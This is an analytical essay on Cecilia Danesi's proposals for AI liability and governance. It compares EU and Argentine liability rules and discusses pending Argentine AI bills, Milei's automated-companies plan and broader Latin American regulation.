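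She can't recover the extra interest under the 1985 directive, even if she can prove that the system is biased. The directive covers only death, personal injury and, above a threshold of 500 ecus (the euro's predecessor), damage to property for private use.

The 2024 directive would help her at almost every earlier step. The scoring system is clearly a product, its developer is a manufacturer, and the evidence rules are designed for this kind of software. But she still hasn't suffered damage that the directive covers. The directive adds medically recognised psychological harm and the loss or corruption of private data to the types of damage covered, and it abolishes the 500-ecu threshold. However, its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, state that pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. If the refusal made her clinically depressed,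 she could claim for that, but she would have to convince a court that an unfair score made the product unsafe.

Danesi criticised this gap in the draft, using the example of a job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software. She found it striking that the strictest instrument for compensating victims left out fundamental rights. In the heading of another section, she called human rights and algorithmic bias the "great absentees" of the reform, but the public copy does not include that section's text. The final directive did not address her criticism, and its recitals state the exclusion explicitly.

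In 2022 the Commission answered this criticism by saying that the AI Act would prevent such violations and that victims could sue under national law with the help of a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to hand over evidence, even before a lawsuit began, and could sometimes have presumed that the fault led to the harm. The Commission was also to consider later whether some operators should face strict liability and compulsory insurance. Danesi welcomed the proposal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year.

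The woman in the example still has a remedy. A 2004 EU directive bans sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, including loans. It entitles victims to real compensation, and once they show facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. She would sue the bank, not the software company, which is fairly good for her because banks can pay. The gap Danesi identifies is therefore smaller in this case than her phrase suggests. The woman's difficulty is finding out how the system scored men, and the AI Liability Directive might have helped with that.

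### Argentina's broader rule

Argentina has no special law on harm caused by AI, but its general rules go further than the EU's. Article 1757 of the Civil and Commercial Code imposes strict liability for the risk or defect of things and for activities that are dangerous by their nature, means or circumstances. Wagner (2025), in *Responsabilidad civil e inteligencia artificial*, explains that a victim only has to prove the damage and the risky thing's involvement in it. The owner or "guardian" must then show an outside cause, such as the victim's own conduct. Neither a government permit nor safety precautions count as a defence. Wagner also argues that the unpredictability of AI is no excuse because, under the code, an accident is not a defence when it is part of the risk of the activity itself.

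A guardian is anyone who uses, directs and controls the thing, or who benefits from it. Zurueta, drawing on a 2018 article by Danesi, says in *Nuevos desafíos de la responsabilidad civil ante la innovación* that this can include whoever repairs and updates the software. Consumers can sue even more parties, because Article 40 of the consumer protection law makes everyone from the manufacturer to the seller jointly liable.

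The woman who didn't get the loan would have a better case here. Wagner counts algorithmic bias among the defects that can lead to liability. The code protects any interest that the law doesn't disapprove of and requires full compensation, so she could claim the extra loan interest and damages for the indignity. Gianfelici (2024), in *La regulación de los daños causados por la Inteligencia Artificial*, gives the similar example of a person who receives a poor credit rating because of a past cancer, and regards it as a flagrant violation of privacy and dignity. The code also allows a preventive action, which Zurueta discusses at length, so the woman might ask a judge to stop the bank from using the system before it harms other applicants.

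This is partly theory because, as Wagner points out, Argentine courts have so far relied on fault in cases about search engines and online marketplaces. In 2014, for example, the Supreme Court decided that Google was not strictly liable for search results linking the model María Belén Rodríguez to pornographic sites. It held that a search engine is liable only if it knew of the unlawful content and failed to act. A court could treat a credit-scoring system the same way.

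Legal scholars mostly favour strict liability. In 2019 the national civil law conference, whose conclusions are influential but not binding, unanimously listed the use of algorithms and AI-operated systems among risky activities. The conference discussed AI again in September 2024 in Pilar, near Buenos Aires. *Daños derivados de la inteligencia artificial*, by Azar, Bonino and colleagues, records the 2024 conclusions and the names of those who voted for and against them. Danesi is not on the list of participants.

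The conference decided, with four members voting against, that the code covers AI systems as things and activities, not as legal persons. No member is recorded as disagreeing that the owner or guardian of a self-driving car is strictly liable and can't blame the AI for a driving error. But by 25 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions, the conference left doctors who use AI under the ordinary rule for professionals, which generally requires fault unless the equipment is defective.

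The most important disagreement was over new legislation. The majority wanted rules for "specific cases" of harm from AI, but the only case it named was platforms that generate unlawful content. Five members opposed this, including the commission's rapporteur, Martín Juárez Ferrer, and Gianfelici, who finds the majority inconsistent. It had just agreed that the ordinary rules on causation apply to AI and that judges can use an existing doctrine to place the burden of proof on the party better able to carry it. She asks why new rules are needed if those work. Her argument is strong for physical accidents but weaker for discrimination, because judges might not treat a scoring system as risky.

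The conference might have resolved that uncertainty, but none of its conclusions mentions algorithmic bias or discrimination. Both are the subject of the first paper in the volume of submissions, *Comisión N° 3 Derecho de Daños* (2024), by Alvarez Haron, Angeli, Azar and others.

### The case against strict liability

A rule that makes someone pay for all the harm an AI system causes may discourage companies from building useful systems. A system that learns can encounter more situations than its maker could test, and it will sometimes cause harm even though nobody could have designed it better. A maker that must pay each time may raise prices or stay out of the market.

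Danesi accepts much of this argument. She argues that producers should not escape liability by pleading that their system was unpredictable, because victims would then go without compensation. But she rejects making producers liable for any harm from unpredictable behaviour, because this would remove the requirement of a defect and, she thinks, discourage the industry. She gives Article 1757 of the Argentine code as an example of such a purely strict system.

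Danesi would still require a defect but make it easier to prove. She adds that clear liability rules can encourage investment, since companies know the consequences in advance. This is a sensible compromise, but the published parts of the thesis offer no figures to support her claims about investment. Argentina has had strict liability for risky things since 1968, so it would have been a good place to look for evidence.

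Quesada Páez (2026), in *La atribución de responsabilidad civil por actos de sistemas autónomos*, also rejects strict liability for the mere use of AI. She would apply it to defective systems, but hold the businesses that configure and use AI systems liable only if they broke legal or technical duties of care. In the loan case, a bank that tested its scoring system properly and still treated women unfairly would owe nothing under her scheme, but would have to pay under Article 1757 if a judge accepted credit scoring as a risky activity.

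## What rules does she want for Argentina and Latin America?

Danesi wants Latin American countries to pass binding AI laws grounded in human rights, and to set up autonomous agencies that can audit both companies and governments. The government of Argentina, her own country, has promised to do nearly the opposite. Danesi presents her proposals in a 2025 chapter for SELA, which is based on a class she gave to diplomats and civil servants. The chapter is short and general, and doesn't discuss any AI laws or bills from the region.

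### Ethical governance and the region's weaknesses

Danesi calls her approach the "ethical governance of AI", by which she means guidelines, principles and institutions that steer the development and use of AI towards the common good, under a shared strategic plan. She refers to *Artificial Intelligence & Foreign Affairs*, a 2025 book she wrote with Torres Jarrín, for its main features. Ethical governance draws on many disciplines, involves companies and civil society as well as governments, applies to every sector, seeks to harmonise rules across borders, and includes regular reviews.

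The plan is meant to cover countries, organisations and any other place that produces or consumes AI. By that definition, a school's chatbot policy and a United Nations treaty both count as ethical governance, so the term does little to narrow what a legislature should do. The regular reviews are the most practical part. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

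Danesi says that more people in Latin America now have internet connections and devices, but that access, effective use and above all skills remain very unequal. Many countries also lack specialists in programming, data analysis, digital law and algorithmic auditing. Governments and companies therefore risk importing systems that nobody there can evaluate, which deepens the region's technological dependence.

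A credit-scoring model shows why local evaluation matters. Suppose a bank in Buenos Aires buys one trained on the records of salaried borrowers in the United States. Many Argentines work informally and have no payslips, so the model might treat a street vendor with a steady income as having none. An audit in the United States could miss this error.

Danesi also blames politics, citing unstable institutions, ministries that coordinate poorly, and weak links between governments, universities and civil society. Officials tend to digitise services without first assessing the risks, and sometimes efficiency is their only criterion.

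### The five proposals

Danesi first proposes laws that follow international human rights standards, including the inter-American treaties. These laws should bind both the public and private sectors and give victims a way to obtain redress. Her second proposal is education, starting with young children and extending to the judges, journalists and officials who will have to deal with biased systems. Her third proposal concerns the national agencies.

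Danesi's fourth proposal is regional cooperation, so that countries can share experience, harmonise standards and build common infrastructure. She also wants them to take joint positions to UNESCO, the G20 and other global forums. Her last proposal is public support for local technology, especially start-ups and social enterprises working on problems such as unequal schooling and access to health care.

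She doesn't rank these proposals or estimate what they would cost. This is a serious omission because, in countries with the weaknesses she describes, the same few specialists would have to draft the laws, train the judges and staff the agencies.

### Agencies with power over the state

The agencies are the most important part of the programme, since the laws would have little effect without someone to enforce them. Danesi wants them to issue opinions, carry out audits, monitor systems as organisations introduce them, and guarantee algorithmic transparency. They should be autonomous, include people from different sectors and act before harm occurs. They would examine the state's systems as well as those of companies, which partly addresses Sáenz Leandro's concern about governments that extend the power of technology firms.

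Danesi doesn't mention binding powers or rules on appointments and funding, which would determine how much power an agency has. Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, and the agency finds that it wrongly flags single mothers. If the agency can only give an opinion, the ministry can ignore it. If the agency can block the purchase but the government can dismiss its director or cut its budget, the director has a strong reason not to block it.

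Argentina's Agency for Access to Public Information enforces the country's data protection law. Its statute gives it functional autonomy and its director a five-year term, but it sits within the office of the president's chief of cabinet. The data protection law, which dates from 2000, set a maximum fine of 100,000 pesos per breach, and inflation has reduced that to less than US$100. A new AI agency with the same powers would have formal autonomy but little practical ability to punish violations.

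The city of Buenos Aires offers a good example of what a stronger agency could do. In 2019 the city connected cameras to a face recognition system to search for fugitives. Police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days that year because the fugitive list had his identity number instead of that of a wanted man with the same name. Civil society groups sued, and in 2022 a judge ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, without the controls its own law required. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023.

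The software had correctly matched Ibarrola's face to the record it was given. An auditor who tested only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong in his case, so Danesi's agencies would also need access to the databases and police procedures used with a system. The case also shows that courts can do some of this checking without a special agency, but only after the harm has happened and only if someone has the means to sue.

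### UNESCO's readiness assessment

Danesi recommends that governments use UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology to find out what they lack before they legislate. The methodology is a questionnaire and consultation process that helps states apply the organisation's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It is used to assess a country rather than a particular AI system.

The assessment covers five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. A national team gathers statistics, such as how many people have internet access, and answers questions about institutions, such as whether the country has a data protection law and who enforces it. The team also consults officials, companies, researchers and civil society. UNESCO then publishes a country report with recommendations.

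Danesi values the method because it reveals gaps in laws and institutions and lets UNESCO adapt its help to each country. For example, a report might show that a country has a reasonable privacy law but no public employee who can test a model. That country should probably train auditors before it writes a long AI statute.

Chile completed its assessment in 2023, then updated its national AI policy and sent Congress an AI bill in May 2024. Danesi would hope for this sequence, but Chile already had an AI policy and a government that wanted to legislate. A readiness report can't make a government want to legislate, and one that opposes regulation can ignore the recommendations.

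### False content and deepfakes

Danesi writes little about generative AI in the SELA chapter, and draws mainly on the World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other kinds of data. The WHO sees uses in diagnosis, advice to patients, paperwork, medical training and drug development, but warns of biased data, disinformation, a lack of transparency and the loss of human supervision. Danesi endorses these warnings and calls for strong ethical and regulatory frameworks.

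Danesi mostly wants to counter false content through education. She calls for specialised science and technology journalism, and for media literacy programmes that help the public judge what they see. These might help a voter doubt a fake video of a candidate, but they do much less for a woman in a pornographic deepfake, because the images can humiliate her even if every viewer knows they are fake. Danesi covers this kind of harm in her course on digital violence.

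Danesi's agencies wouldn't help this woman much either, because they would examine systems, and she needs particular images removed quickly. Argentina's 2023 "Olimpia Law" offers a more direct remedy for part of the problem, without depending on a general AI law. It added digital violence to the existing law on violence against women. It covers edited intimate material as well as real recordings, and it lets judges order platforms to take the material down.

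### Argentina's guidelines and pending bills

Argentina has no general AI law. *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a legislative dossier from the library of Argentina's Congress, found no specific statute on the use of AI. The first item in its list of existing rules is a set of recommendations that the government issued in June 2023 for public bodies that develop or use AI. According to these, an algorithm can't bear responsibility for what people do through it because it can't decide freely. The data protection agency started an AI transparency programme later in 2023. The recommendations and the programme both fit Danesi's principles, but neither gives a rejected job applicant a new enforceable right.

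Guilera, Pomares and colleagues (2025) analysed 43 AI bills then before Congress in *Marcos regulatorios de la IA*. Glasserman Apicella (2025) reproduced and commented on several bills in *En Argentina ¿se busca regular la IA?*, written for DataGénero, an Argentine observatory that studies data and gender. One of those bills would amend the law on the national science and technology system instead of creating a separate AI regime.

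*Responsabilidad Algorítmica y Promoción de la Robótica, Algoritmos Verdes e Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) may be the closest to Danesi's ideas among the bills in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina. It would create certificates of good practice and a register of significant risks, and it would promote AI in small and medium-sized companies. Its title includes "green algorithms", a term Danesi uses in *El imperio de los algoritmos*. But a certificate's value depends on what is examined before it is issued. A company could get one for having a written policy on bias, without the kind of audit Danesi wants, which would check whom its system rejects.

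Other bills have different priorities. The 39-page *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* combines AI regulation and supervision with support for national industry and "technological sovereignty", meaning that the country should develop its own capabilities. *Marco Regulatoria de la Inteligencia Artificial* stresses human rights, privacy, security and democracy. It defines AI as any simulation of human intelligence by machines, which could cover both a simple chess program and a system that screens benefit claims. *Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA* (2025) would set out values and principles to guide public bodies and help private organisations adopt them.

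An Argentine bill generally lapses if neither chamber passes it by the end of the parliamentary year after the one in which it was introduced. The 2024 bill has therefore probably lapsed, and the 2025 bill has until the end of February 2027.

### The government's plan for automated companies

President Javier Milei's government has focused on company law. In June 2026, Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, explained their plan for AI in a *Financial Times* column. According to iProfesional's *Milei llevó al Financial Times su plan para desarrollar la IA* (2026), they promised to keep AI unregulated so that it could develop without premature and poorly understood rules. They argued that machines and the legal form of the company had together produced modern prosperity, and that AI now needs its own legal form.

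Their bill would replace the companies law of 1972. It would allow "automated companies" run by algorithms or AI, and recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which operate through software on a shared digital ledger. Such a company could sign contracts, do business and owe debts without permanent human management. The company, not the AI model, would be the legal person. However, Culshaw (2026), in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*, described the bill as granting legal personality to AI itself, and reported that technology analysts called it a leap into the void.

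At the first Senate hearing, Sturzenegger and two other officials defended the bill for more than an hour. One of them, Paula Taddei Farfán, argued that the state should stop assuming it knows better than private individuals how to organise a business. Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the bill raised objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The committee adjourned without a decision.

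The government made a concession on liability in August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that an automated company would need a responsible person or legal entity able to control its systems. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded that this rules out companies with no human involvement. That depends on the final wording, because a "legal entity" may be another company. If an automated company could name a second company with no assets as its controller, victims would know whom to sue but would recover nothing.

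The August change moves the bill closer to the 2023 guidelines, which keep responsibility with people. But it addresses only who is responsible for harm after it happens. Danesi also wants someone to look for bias beforehand, which the announced change doesn't require. The bill was still in committee when El Día reported the change.

### Brazil, Chile, Peru and a common position

Three other countries have moved closer to Danesi's model. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Under the bill, the national data protection authority would coordinate supervision. Chile's lower house passed a risk-based bill in October 2025 that would give supervision to a new data protection agency, under a privacy law due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Peru went further, passing an AI law in 2023 and issuing detailed regulations in September 2025. But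 its supervisor is part of the prime minister's office, so it lacks the autonomy Danesi wants.

These differences make joint positions difficult. Danesi suggests that countries prepare them through SELA or the UN's regional economic commission, or through blocs such as Mercosur and the Pacific Alliance. Mercosur decides by consensus, so Argentina could block a common position there. Milei's government has also moved away from the UN bodies that Danesi considers the natural place to build global rules. In September 2024 it dissociated itself from the UN's Pact for the Future, whose annexed digital compact includes commitments on AI governance, and in February 2025 it announced it would leave the World Health Organization.

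Technical cooperation among willing countries looks more realistic. If the same company sells a credit-scoring system in Lima, Santiago and São Paulo, the three countries' supervisors could share one examination of its design and training data. Each would then only have to test the system's results on its own population. This would make better use of the few auditors the region has, and it wouldn't require Argentina's consent.

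### The case for lighter rules

Milei and Sturzenegger disagree with Danesi mainly about timing. She thinks discrimination and technological dependence are already serious enough to justify binding law, while they think lawmakers who write rules now will misjudge a technology that is still changing and drive investment elsewhere. In October, Sturzenegger told the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence that the country had a chance to get ahead of the world (Menghini, 2026, *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”*).

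According to Menghini (2026), in *No hay evidencia*, the society's president, Alexander Ditzend, sees "no evidence" that AI endangers humanity but also wants people to adopt it conscientiously. Danesi instead bases her case on unfair decisions about jobs, credit and public services.

Many people in the Argentine debate take positions between hers and the government's. The business newspaper El Cronista describes experts as split between general controls and separate rules for each sector, with most agreeing on some "minimum regulation". Sector rules would use existing expertise by letting the central bank deal with credit scoring and the health authorities with diagnostic software, but they might leave recruitment tools without a supervisor. A computing expert quoted in another El Cronista article prefers a single body like Uruguay's AGESIC, which brings together the state's digital policy.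 AGESIC answers to the presidency, so this model would do more to solve the shortage of specialists than to make the regulator independent.

There is little evidence that the absence of AI rules attracts investment to Argentina. In October 2025 OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia worth up to $25 billion. The letter doesn't guarantee that the centre will be built, and Argentina also offers large investors tax breaks, cool weather and plenty of land and energy. To show that the lack of rules matters, the government would need to find companies that chose Argentina over Brazil or Chile for that reason.

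Argentina is also more regulated than the column suggests. Its rules on consumer protection, data and strict liability already apply to companies that use AI, and an Argentine firm that sells a high-risk system in Europe must follow the EU's AI Act whatever Argentina's Congress decides. A clear AI law might even make companies less uncertain about how judges will apply the old rules.

The best argument for lighter rules comes from Danesi's own diagnosis. If a country has few auditors and unstable institutions, a broad AI law may produce paperwork for companies and little protection for anyone else. New York City had far more resources and still struggled to enforce a much narrower law. A sensible first step would be an agency that audits only the AI systems the state buys. It would need fewer specialists, place few burdens on private investors, and cover welfare and policing, where people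 usually can't choose another provider.

### AI as extraction

Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico who coordinates a Latin American feminist AI network, thinks the problem starts earlier, with who owns the technology. At a Vatican conference in 2026, she called AI a form of "extractivism" in which a handful of corporations control the whole production chain, from mines to data, and take resources from other countries to maximise their profits (González, 2026). She said a mostly white and male industry then trains models on narrow data that leave out much of the world's population, languages and knowledge.

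Ricaurte and Danesi both want strict regulation, education and local innovation, and both warn about biased decisions on jobs and credit. Danesi also criticises technological dependence and ends her chapter by calling technology a common good. But she asks the large companies to assess their ethical impact, publish transparency reports and join the discussion, and she would make their accountability a legal duty, whereas Ricaurte wants public and community alternatives to these companies.

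The difference between Danesi and Ricaurte is clear if a foreign company sells a hiring tool that passes every audit. The tool would meet Danesi's main concern, because it treats applicants fairly. Ricaurte could still object that the fees and the data go abroad, and that Latin Americans had no say in how the tool was built. To judge Ricaurte's objection, one would need to know how much of the revenue stays in the region, who may reuse the data, and what local alternatives would cost.

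The word "extraction" fits some of these things better than others. Copper that leaves a country is gone, but the original owner of data still has them after they are copied. People do lose privacy and bargaining power when their data are taken, and the law can protect both without public ownership of AI.

Danesi's criticism also covers AI's use of physical resources, which an algorithmic audit would miss. Google planned a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, where residents objected to the amount of water it would use. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Danesi's "green algorithms" are also meant to reduce AI's environmental impact, but in Cerrillos the pressure came from residents and environmental law.
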